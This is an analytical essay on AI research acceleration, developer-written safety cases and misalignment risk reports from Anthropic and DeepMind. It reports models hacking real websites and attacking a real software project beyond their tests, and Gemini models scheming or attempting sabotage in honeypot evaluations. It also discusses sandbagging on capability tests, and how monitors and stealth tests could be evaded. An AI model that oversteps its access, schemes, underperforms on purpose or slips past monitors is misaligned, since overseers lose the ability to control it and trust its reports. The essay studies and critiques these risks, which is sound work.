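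The main public evidence is an index that combines the results of many tests. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Treating that interval roughly as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale gives about a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later speed-up look larger.

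METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but was quite unsure. It was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, was not the cause. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and gives her own view. Her conclusion is compatible with that of the researchers who leaned towards no, because they were judging the situation in July and she relies on data up to October.

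Outsiders predicted the acceleration no better than Anthropic did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Outsiders also had less evidence. Mowshowitz writes that, from public models alone, one could argue that there had been a single jump when Mythos appeared and no lasting change in pace, but this argument fails once the unreleased models are included.

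In a filing to investors on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, as Zinner recounts, it added that this had happened before. Eight days later it declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models. Using forecasts makes sense when test results arrive long after the research behind them. But the filing does not specify which models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, so outsiders cannot check whether the forecast proves right.

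### Twelve times faster, or twice as fast

In informal polls on the company's chat system, Anthropic staff estimated an average personal speed-up of about 12 times from the strongest internal model. Brinsa notes that METR treated this as very loose evidence. Personal speed-up also differs from what the threshold measures, according to the policy, since a faster researcher still has to wait for computers to run her experiments.

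Cotra explains how the two figures could be consistent. A model's effective resources are its training compute multiplied by its software efficiency. If each normally triples in a year, effective resources grow ninefold, as in the earlier example. Doubling the pace fits two years of growth into one, so they grow 81-fold. If training compute still only triples, software efficiency has to grow 27-fold, which is three normal years of software progress in one.

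Better software takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally. If so, the pace of software progress grows with the square root of the researchers' speed, and researchers would have to work nine times as fast to triple that pace without extra computing power. She allows for a range of four to nine times, then raises her estimate to about ten because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Her figure is close to what the staff reported, though she calls it very uncertain.

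The match is weaker support than it seems. Without the allowance for harder ideas, researchers in the example who are 12 times faster would speed up overall progress by a factor of 2.2. If they overestimate their speed, as the programmers in METR's trial did, and are really four times faster, the factor is only 1.5. The first figure is above the threshold and the second is well below it, so the polls cannot settle whether Anthropic has crossed it.

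Counting lines of code has a similar weakness. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that lines of code per engineer per day had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from the increase that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

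### Precautions and false alarms

Companies sometimes act before they know that a model has crossed a threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people make biological weapons, so it applied stronger safeguards. It decided that Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released alongside it, was below the threshold and did not need them. Anthropic published test results for both models but did not explain how it used them to reach its decision on Sonnet 4.

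A precaution like this can be sensible even if it usually turns out to be unnecessary. If releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would be 50 times as bad as the burden of applying them, they are worth applying whenever the chance of danger is above 2%. A lab that applies them to twenty models, each with a 5% chance of being dangerous, should expect about nineteen false alarms, yet every decision will have been sound. A run of false alarms therefore doesn't prove that a lab exaggerates. To check its calibration, outsiders would need to know how likely the lab thought it was that each model was dangerous.

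Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, citing a leap in its ability to hack. None of the policy's four thresholds covers hacking in general, so the restriction did not come from one of them. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the August risk report still left cyberattacks out of its core threats. A company can hold a model back without a threshold, as Anthropic did, but then nobody can check the decision against a definition or pass mark fixed in advance.

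## Where safety cases go wrong when the developer writes them

A lab can conclude that a model is below a threshold without explaining how the test scores support that conclusion. A safety case requires the lab to set out its reasoning step by step, so that others can see what the conclusion depends on. But the people who write safety cases usually work for the company that built the system, and safety engineers have long argued over whether people in that position can avoid simply confirming what they already believed.

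### Claims, evidence and doubts

A claim in a safety case states that something has a certain property, such as "The train is safe", the example in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024). Evidence is a trustworthy fact that bears on a claim. An argument explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, is enough to establish a larger claim. Side claims state the argument's assumptions.

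Suppose a company wants to show that its chatbot will not give the public a recipe for a toxin. A small safety case might look like this:

- Main claim: no member of the public will get a working recipe from the chatbot.
- Argument: a recipe can only get out through a conversation, so it is enough that a working filter checks every conversation.
- Smaller claim: the filter works. Evidence: it blocked all 500 dangerous requests in a test.
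- Smaller claim: the filter checks every conversation. Evidence: the settings on the company's servers.
- Side claim: the 500 test requests resemble those that real users would make.

A defeater is a doubt that would overturn one of these steps. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the support for it. A tester who gets a recipe past the filter has rebutted the claim that the filter works. If she instead learns that the engineers tuned the filter on the same 500 requests used to test it, she has undercut the claim, because the filter may still work but the test no longer shows that it does. Anthropic's discovery that its bioweapon filters had missed contractors' conversations would have rebutted a claim that the filters checked everything.

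In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a doubt about a claim is called a defeater. If it is unresolved, that claim is unsupported, and so is every claim above it, up to the main one. The developer must either refute the doubt or openly accept it as a remaining risk. An unsupported claim may still be true. The chatbot whose filter had a flawed test, for example, might never give anyone a recipe.

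### Why authors tend to find safety

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is the best-known critic of safety cases. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports a conclusion one has already reached, as one of the problems she sees. An author whose task is to argue that a system is safe starts with that conclusion.

This can happen without dishonesty. Suppose that each test of a system gives a reassuring result 90% of the time if the system is safe, and 50% of the time if it is not. Five reassuring results in five tests are then about 19 times as likely if the system is safe. But suppose the author ran ten tests, set some aside as badly designed, and reported the best five. A safe system would almost always produce at least five reassuring results in ten tests, but an unsafe one would do so 62% of the time, so the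 five she reports are only 1.6 times as likely if the system is safe. She may have had a decent reason for dropping each test. The bias comes from looking for faults only in the tests with disappointing results, much as Anthropic followed up only the worrying answers to its staff survey.

*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research showing that a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to produce. Leveson advises trying to show that the system is unsafe instead. She has also suggested that regulators who read safety cases start to think like the people who wrote them, when they should be challenging their reasoning.

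Not everyone accepts that safety cases are especially prone to bias. In the thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* on a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2014) responded to that suggestion by asking why the engineers who check designs in civil aviation did not suffer badly from the same bias. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, another post on the list, reported that some companies present the same case for the same equipment under both systems, and that assessors who work with safety cases show no systematic bias. Both posts rely on the impressions of experienced people rather than measurements. They suggest that the problem is wider than safety cases, since a manufacturer who supplies test results for any kind of approval also hopes to pass.

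### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe, according to Haddon-Cave's (2013) speech on the accident, *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety*. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had finished a safety case for the Nimrod only 18 months earlier. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

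Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called this safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009). It was full of errors and missed the key dangers. He found that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Writing the safety case therefore became a paperwork exercise, according to the account quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Thirty years of flying was good evidence that a Nimrod would probably survive its next flight, but it could not rule out the kind of rare, deadly fault that the safety case was supposed to find.

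The safety researchers Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander use the term "probative blindness" for safety work that reassures people but could not have changed their minds. The work on the Nimrod fits that description, as would an AI test whose score could not have changed the lab's verdict.

No founder was involved in the Nimrod's safety case. Several organisations were optimistic because of the aircraft's record, even though QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was acting as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave also blamed incompetence and cynicism, so overconfidence was only one of the causes.

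Critics and defenders of safety cases can both cite Haddon-Cave's report. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* notes that the report named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident and described a "culture of paper safety". But Haddon-Cave also concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. Lord Cullen, who led an inquiry into a British rail disaster, made a similar complaint. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes him as saying that safety cases were meant as "an aid to thinking about risk".

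### What a written argument is good for

A safety argument is much easier to challenge when it is written down. Haddon-Cave could identify the errors in the Nimrod's safety case because it was in writing. A shared feeling that the aircraft was safe would have been just as wrong, but would have given him less to examine. But a written argument helps the people on board only if someone challenges it before an accident.

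Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who study safety cases, reject some criticism of them because it rests on false premises, such as the idea that engineers always write the case after finishing the system. They consider confirmation bias a credible objection. They also point out that the question of whether an activity works and is worth the cost applies to all safety activities, and that nobody has answered it for most of them.

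International standards for road vehicles, railway electronics and radioactive waste recommend safety cases, but *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) found that researchers knew little even about what safety experts thought of them. Showing that safety cases prevent accidents would be much harder than learning what experts think, because serious accidents are rare and an industry that adopts safety cases usually changes other rules at the same time.

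Methods for calculating how confident a reader should be in a safety case also have little evidence behind them. A NASA study, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, found that the inventors of these methods usually give one example where the method produces a plausible answer, and rarely run a controlled experiment or check the method against past cases. Safety cases from AI labs are therefore useful mainly because outsiders can criticise them, which they can do only if the labs publish them.

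### DeepMind's argument that Gemini could not scheme

A scheming model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Evans, Kokotajlo, Bushnaq and their co-authors (2024) sketched three arguments a developer could make that a model will not cause a catastrophe by scheming: the model is unable to scheme, it could not do harm by scheming, or safeguards would stop it.

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case, based mainly on inability, which concluded that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm by scheming. DeepMind argued that to cause such harm, a model must have at least basic situational awareness, meaning that it can discover and use relevant facts about its own deployment. It must also be as good as the most skilled humans at stealth, which means getting around oversight. Based on 11 tests of situational awareness and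 five of stealth, DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

DeepMind arrived at such a high stealth requirement by comparing AI with employees. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill to do the same.

If a model needs both abilities to cause severe harm, the argument has a safety margin, because the tests would have to be wrong about both. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the tests missed situational awareness and an independent 10% chance that they missed stealth. The chance that the model has both is 1%. But if either ability is enough, the chance that it has what it needs is 19%. The strength of the argument therefore depends heavily on whether DeepMind was right that a scheming model needs both.

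### Four months of criticism

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six people, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or about four person-months altogether. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise, the reviewers relied on published documents.

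They used Assurance 2.0, a method proposed by Bloomfield and Rushby (2020). It keeps the usual claims, arguments and evidence, but authors must also search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail, and record how they answered each one. Reviewers can write counter-cases, structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. To weigh a piece of evidence, they ask how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

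Several of the reviewers' objections concern the scope of the claim. In its diagram of the argument, DeepMind claimed that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", which covers far more than scheming. DeepMind's paper did not define severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own threshold of about $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in one incident. DeepMind also did not explain whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide whether to release the model or had written it as research.

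DeepMind could answer most of these objections by claiming less. It could say, for instance, that Gemini 2.5 Pro is very unlikely to cause losses above $1 billion by scheming when DeepMind's own staff use it with a stated set of tools over the next four months. Accidents and misuse would then need separate safety cases, but the argument about scheming would still hold.

### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

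The comparison with employees is more vulnerable. In the diagram, DeepMind stated that people under ordinary oversight "cannot cause severe harm" and gave its evidence as "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph of reasoning. They offered two counter-examples:

- On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. One estimate put the losses in the UK alone at $2 billion or more.
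- On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million.

CrowdStrike and Knight Capital each caused enormous damage with one approved change, and nobody had to hide anything. CrowdStrike's update shows that DeepMind's statement about employees is false as worded. Knight Capital's loss is a weaker example because it was less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold.

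Both were accidents, however, and DeepMind's argument was about sabotage, so they do not directly show how much stealth a saboteur needs. But if a disastrous change made by mistake can pass review, one that a model has disguised as a mistake might pass too. The reviewers mention a closer parallel in an appendix. The French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion in 2008 after a trader concealed unauthorised bets. He deliberately evaded the bank's controls, although it is debatable whether he was exceptionally skilled at it.

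DeepMind's conclusion could still hold if its oversight is much better than that of these companies. DeepMind would have to describe that oversight and show that it works on AI systems, which can act faster than people and produce more than people can check. It would also have to show that the oversight will last. DeepMind acknowledged that a company might save money by watching its AI systems less closely than its staff. A safety case that relies on oversight is partly a forecast of how the company will behave, and founders tend to be optimistic about their companies.

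### What the tests could show

The reviewers also doubted that the tests supported the other branch of the argument. Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness checked much the same thing, whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task. The reviewers therefore counted only about three separate tests. If a model with basic situational awareness still failed each test half the time, it would fail all of 11 independent tests once in 2,048 attempts, but all of three once in eight.

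The reviewers thought two of the five stealth tests gave the claim real support. One required the model to cover its tracks, and the other required it to get forbidden content past an automatic monitor. Two more tests counted weakly against the claim, including one in which models swayed people's decisions without detection between 35% and 56% of the time.

DeepMind had also tested the model largely in isolation. The reviewers mapped out a realistic internal system with 11 parts, including memory, tools, monitors and human supervisors, but DeepMind's tests covered only the language model. The other parts can make up for abilities that the model lacks. If the model's instructions describe the company's network, for example, it does not have to discover those details. If it can work through a long series of steps that each look harmless, it may need less stealth. The reviewers judged the tests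 to be moderate evidence that the model lacked the behaviours tested, but weak evidence that it lacked the abilities that would matter in use.

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to deal with. A model that is aware of its situation could recognise a test of that awareness and fail on purpose, so treating failure as proof of inability assumes part of what the test is supposed to show. The worry is logically sound, but how much it matters depends on the model. A model that struggles with simple tasks throughout its work is less likely to be faking than one that fails only tests of dangerous capabilities.

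The reviewers' broadest objection is that behavioural tests alone can never establish the failure rates of around one in a billion that other industries expect of systems that can cause severe harm. This objection applies equally to every AI company's tests, so it is a reason to demand other kinds of evidence, but it doesn't show that DeepMind's safety case is worse than others.

Together, the objections about oversight and about the untested parts of the system defeat the argument as DeepMind published it, because each undermines a step that the conclusion needs. They do not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could scheme, and the reviewers said explicitly that their counter-cases were not meant to show that severe harm would occur.

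### Doubts that DeepMind had already listed

The review lists 20 defeaters, and DeepMind had raised half of them itself. It had noted, for instance, that its tests might be too specific, that it had compared the model with very few people, and that AI systems might have more opportunities than employees to do harm. It still expected its conclusion to hold in the near future, and did not explain why the remaining risk was acceptable. If confirmation bias affected DeepMind's staff, it affected how much weight they gave their doubts more than whether they noticed them. A rule that authors must resolve their doubts, and not just list them, might have fixed this.

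A drawback of that stricter rule is that an unresolved doubt about a test's arbitrary pass mark counts as much against the main claim as a doubt about the whole system of oversight. Someone deciding whether to release a model still has to judge which doubts matter.

Barrett and colleagues praised DeepMind for publishing the argument and its tests, and called the case more explicit than most public justifications for releasing a frontier model. They regarded its gaps as typical of the field. A company that had published only its conclusion would have avoided nearly all of this criticism, so the long list of known faults doesn't show that DeepMind was less careful than its rivals.

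DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply, but its approach has changed. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published ten days before the review's date, introduced a warning level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it if DeepMind cannot rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control without further safeguards. Stealth now means getting around "basic oversight mechanisms", a lower threshold than matching the most skilled humans. DeepMind promises regular risk assessments for models at this level, but requires safety cases only at higher, "critical" levels.

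DeepMind researchers have since tested whether the company's models scheme when they have the chance. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini models coding tasks in Google's real alignment research code. The models did not scheme unprompted, but they sometimes schemed or attempted sabotage when the researchers gave them a hidden goal or encouraged them to act more independently. The setting was more realistic than in many earlier tests, and the models seldom suspected they were being tested. But the results support the claim that a model will not scheme in ordinary use, which is different from DeepMind's 2025 argument that its model could not scheme successfully.

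### Which steps of the review helped

The reviewers found many of the main problems in the first stage, when each read the safety case alone and noted doubts. Those with more experience of AI and safety work found more. The reviewers could already see that the case was incomplete, and if they had been in close contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected it then and asked for the missing information.

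The reviewers developed their doubts further in the later stages. They traced routes to harm and found some that required neither stealth nor situational awareness, such as an engineer giving a coding agent too much access. The counter-cases helped them turn scattered objections into arguments that a developer could answer. Formally weighing the evidence made them look at it from several angles, but they did not find the results directly useful and recommended the step only if time allowed. They never returned to a few of their early doubts, including whether a model might be able to scheme partly or only some of the time.

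The review does not show how much Assurance 2.0 contributed, because no second team examined the same safety case without it. Bloomfield, one of the method's inventors, was also on the review team. The first reading revealed so much that six experienced people with no formal method might have done nearly as well.

Barrett and colleagues recommend naming the company, rather than individual employees, as the author of a safety case, because people are uncomfortable criticising a colleague's work and having their own criticised. Removing names, such as the four on Anthropic's trial sabotage report, might make staff more willing to point out faults, but it would make it harder for outsiders to learn whose judgement they are relying on.

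The reviewers followed Leveson's advice and set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. This counteracts the authors' bias with an opposite one, so it can also produce false alarms, because a reviewer looking for failures may accept a weak counter-example as readily as an author accepts a weak test.

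## How a lab arrives at "low risk"

In the misalignment section of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic makes a more modest claim than DeepMind did about Gemini. It accepts that its models sometimes misbehave, but argues that the expected catastrophic harm from this is low. The section covers the models that existed on 15 July 2026. The most capable were Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a slightly stronger model overall, which is internal and which Anthropic does not plan to release, according to Axios.

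### Eight claims behind one word

Anthropic calls a computation inside a model misaligned if it could affect the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would object. They might object, for example, because the computation was unethical, illegal or contrary to the company's published principles for Claude. Mowshowitz, who quotes the definition, notes that the threat model leaves out honest mistakes and sloppy code.

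Anthropic lists eight routes from misalignment to catastrophe. A model might hold back effort on safety research or sabotage it. It might plant flaws in code or in training data to help future models. It might copy itself out of the company or keep running inside it without permission. Or it might undermine research at another AI developer or decisions in a major government.

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a guide to the report on LessWrong, explains how Anthropic combines these into one estimate. For each kind of misalignment, the calculation is:

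expected harm = chance that it exists × harm if it does × share of that harm nobody prevents

Anthropic distinguishes misalignment it already knows about from misalignment it may have missed. It divides the second group into pervasive misalignment, which would appear across a wide range of inputs, and context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in particular situations. According to the guide, Anthropic rates the factors as follows:

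| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if it does | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has observed it | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low, combined with harm | Low, combined with chance | Low |

Multiplying vague ratings makes the result even vaguer. Known misalignment certainly exists, so its risk rating depends on the two factors that Anthropic calls "low". If "low" means 1% for each factor, the expected harm is one ten-thousandth of the worst case. If it means 10%, the expected harm is one hundredth of the worst case, which is 100 times as much.

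Anthropic's total also includes the risk of harm by a route not on its list and the risk of harm from misalignment that someone built in deliberately. Anthropic rates both low. The guide calls both arguments unsatisfying. The first amounts to saying that Anthropic tried hard to think of other routes, and the second that a saboteur would struggle to evade monitoring and would have little reason to try.

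### The claim that supports the others

The most important of Anthropic's eight claims, which is not part of the multiplication, is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate and restrain them. In tests, the models were bad at reasoning without writing it down, keeping incriminating plans out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and choosing the right moments to misbehave.

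Several other claims depend on this one. For example, Anthropic has not seen severe, pervasive misalignment in its earlier models, and infers that Mythos 5 and Model 2, which it trained similarly, are unlikely to have it either. That inference holds only if the earlier models could not have hidden such misalignment. Mowshowitz adds that the evidence about covert capabilities also comes from tests, and that a model with such capabilities might recognise a test and conceal them.

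Anthropic has other evidence against pervasive misalignment. When its researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the misalignment was easy to see, so Anthropic expects that it would notice the same thing arising by accident. Anthropic also thinks a model is highly unlikely to behave well throughout training and badly once in use. The guide's author thinks the experiments are weak evidence alone, but finds the case reasonable when all the evidence is considered together.

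The argument that safeguards would prevent most of the harm depends on four claims all being true. A model that wanted to do damage would probably have to try many times, many of the attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors its models, the monitors would catch at least one, and staff would then step in. Suppose a monitor catches one attempt in five and the model tries 20 times. The chance of catching it at least once is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. But if there is a one-in-ten chance that nobody is monitoring that part of the system, the chance falls to about 89%, and more attempts can never raise it above 90%.

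Anthropic names four limitations. Its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. They may also recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks, and some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Anthropic concedes elsewhere in the report that many of its claims would fail if the models did have strong covert capabilities. It also included Claude's review of the assessment. According to Mowshowitz, the review raised the concern that training had shaped the models to do well on what the alignment assessment measures.

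These are substantial admissions, and an author determined to reassure would have left some of them out. But they are hard to turn into a rating, because Anthropic says the central claim may be wrong without saying how likely it thinks that is or how high the risk would then be.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's wording changed little at first. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026 reached almost the same verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 as Bowman and colleagues had reached on Opus 4 and 4.1 in the October 2025 pilot. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as higher, but still "very low".

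The rating next appeared to change by mistake, when the summary of the system card for Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, described the alignment risk as "low". On 25 June, Anthropic corrected this to "very low" to match the body of the document. Seven weeks later, it published the August report, in which the rating was actually "low". METR had also used the two terms loosely. In its review of the October 2025 report, it called the sabotage risk "low" in the summary but agreed further on that it was "very low".

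Anthropic attributed the August change to recent cybersecurity incidents. By Mowshowitz's account, its claims still implied that the risk through the eight routes was very low, but it chose "low" out of caution because it had become less certain. Mowshowitz agrees with the higher rating. He points out that Anthropic had rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", so the total risk, which includes it, could not be rated any lower.

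The ratings are therefore a poor measure of how much the danger grew. Part of the last increase reflects doubt about the argument, and the scope has also changed. The 2025 pilot covered nine routes to catastrophe, including leaks that sabotage the developer, which is not among the eight covered in August 2026. One of the pilot's three main claims was that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks, especially those that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. The eight main claims in August include nothing as simple about the newer models.

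### METR's three verdicts

METR reviewed the ratings three times and agreed with the conclusion each time, but its reasons for agreeing depended less and less on Anthropic's argument.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found the evidence mostly clear and strong enough to support the conclusion. An earlier version listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. Anthropic fixed many of these before the final version, which listed three significant and nine minor issues, including some new ones.

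The main dispute was over Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought this might be true but not be enough, because a model may need very little reasoning to favour a bad goal or notice that it is being tested. In theory, Opus 4 could do a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without writing it down. METR therefore thought Anthropic might be overconfident about how the model tended to behave and how reliably monitors would catch it. It also asked Anthropic to specify which evidence was critical, so that readers could see what result would have changed the conclusion.

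In its March 2026 review, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but called several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It worried most that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened the alignment assessment. The assessment had also missed some minor misbehaviour, so METR suspected that similar behaviour remained undetected. METR said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

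The third review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, covered the August report and gave METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They worked only from the internal version of the report, with far less access than METR had for its later study of automated research.

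METR has agreed with Anthropic three times in a row, but a method that always finds low risk would also be right whenever the risk is low. In its third verdict, METR comes close to saying that Anthropic's method might reach the same conclusion if the risk were high. METR also drew reassurance from other evidence, but that reassurance may not last. Models are becoming more capable, and weeks of uneventful public use don't show that Model 2, which the public cannot use, is safe.

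### When the argument may be wrong

An estimate usually gives the risk on the assumption that the reasoning behind it is sound. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set out how to allow for the possibility that it isn't in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which discusses the reports arguing that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would not destroy the Earth. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then:

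P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Here P(X|A) is the chance of disaster if the argument is sound, which is the figure a safety report normally gives, and P(X|not A) is the chance if the argument is flawed.

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a million. There is a 1% chance that its argument is flawed, and if so, the risk is one in a thousand. The total is:

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

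The total is about 11 in a million, and ten of the 11 come from the possibility of a flaw. More analysis of the same kind would hardly help, because even if it lowered the argument's estimate to one in ten million, the total would still be about ten in a million. Halving the chance of a flaw would lower the total to about six in a million.

A flawed safety argument does not make a disaster likely. A bad proof that a teapot will not explode, for example, does not make the teapot more dangerous. When an argument is flawed, we have to estimate the risk without it, and for a new technology people's estimates can differ by several orders of magnitude.

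A flaw in Anthropic's claim about covert capabilities could affect several factors at once. Suppose that if the claim is true, there is a 1% chance of unknown pervasive misalignment and a 30% chance that safeguards would fail to stop the harm, for a combined risk of 0.3%. If the claim is false, Anthropic has less reason to trust both its tests and its monitors, so the figures might be 10% and 90%, for a combined risk of 9%. With a 10% chance that the claim is false, the overall risk is 0.9 × 0.3% + 0.1 × 9%, or about 1.2%. That is about four times the risk if the claim is true, and most of it comes from the 10% chance that the claim is false.

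The formula also makes sense of METR's October verdict. One can doubt Anthropic's argument and still call the risk low if today's models could do little damage even when the argument fails. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the argument is flawed. If the risk in that case is one in 1,000, the possible flaw adds one in 5,000 to the total. If a more capable later model raises that figure to one in ten, the same argument, with the same chance of a flaw, leaves a risk of at least one in 50. A company that reuses its reasoning for each new model can therefore become much less safe without making a new mistake.

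The chance that a safety argument is flawed has to be estimated, and overprecise authors will tend to estimate it too low. But the premises of such arguments fail much more often than catastrophes happen, so they are easier to check. An outsider could list the premises in each of a company's reports and count how many turned out to be false within a year. The events of 2026 provide some early entries.

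### The incidents of 2026

During the summer, it emerged that AI models had acted against real computer systems outside the tests their developers thought confined them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the incident that later alarmed Amodei. This prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found incidents it had not noticed. According to Mowshowitz, a model had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times in one evaluation, and it hacked real websites in three incidents.

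Behaviour this rare is easy to miss. If each incident took place in a single run, someone who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of finding any of the incidents. A 95% chance would have required reading 63% of the runs. That is why Anthropic relies on automated monitoring, and why Mowshowitz asks how sure the company can be that it would notice something worse.

Suppose that good monitoring would overlook such incidents 10% of the time and poor monitoring 80% of the time. Someone who had been 80% sure that the monitoring was good should be only 33% sure after learning that it overlooked them. The exact figures are guesses, but the oversight is clearly evidence against the monitoring. So is the gap in the bioweapon filters, which also went unnoticed for months.

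The incidents are much weaker evidence about the chance of a catastrophe. None came close to one, and a low rating for catastrophic risk does not rule out smaller harms. They also happened in tests, where developers often switch off the usual safeguards and push models to attack things. So they weaken the company's rating only by weakening the premise that Anthropic would detect misbehaviour. Months without a catastrophe barely support the rating, for the same reasons that one rare event is a poor test of calibration.

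After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic became less confident that accidental misalignment would be easy to spot, according to the LessWrong guide, even though the attack involved a competitor's agents. But it published the August report before it had reviewed the transcripts of another incident, in which its own Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a cybersecurity test by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

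### Misconfiguration or misaligned goals

Anthropic told Congress in a letter that incidents of this kind were "a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later retreated from the letter. Mowshowitz reports that the letter is another item on Nathan Calvin's list that Amodei agreed the company could have handled better.

The choice of explanation affects the risk estimate. If a model attacks a website because it believes the site is part of an exercise, it has made an honest mistake, which Anthropic's threat model excludes. If it knows the site is real, or doesn't care whether it is, the attack is known misalignment and counts toward the estimate. Both explanations may be partly right, because a misconfigured test can explain how a model reached the internet but not what it chose to do there.

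The UK institute tested whether its own incident happened because the model mistakenly believed that nothing was real. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), it reported replaying the scenario and telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful. The mistaken belief therefore does not explain the behaviour, at least in this case. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

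An optimistic company would probably blame a misconfiguration first, since a faulty setting is easier to fix than a faulty model. A company worried about regulation would probably do the same, and an impartial engineer who had only just found the open connection might too. Anthropic's retreat shows that its first explanation was too confident, but not why it was.

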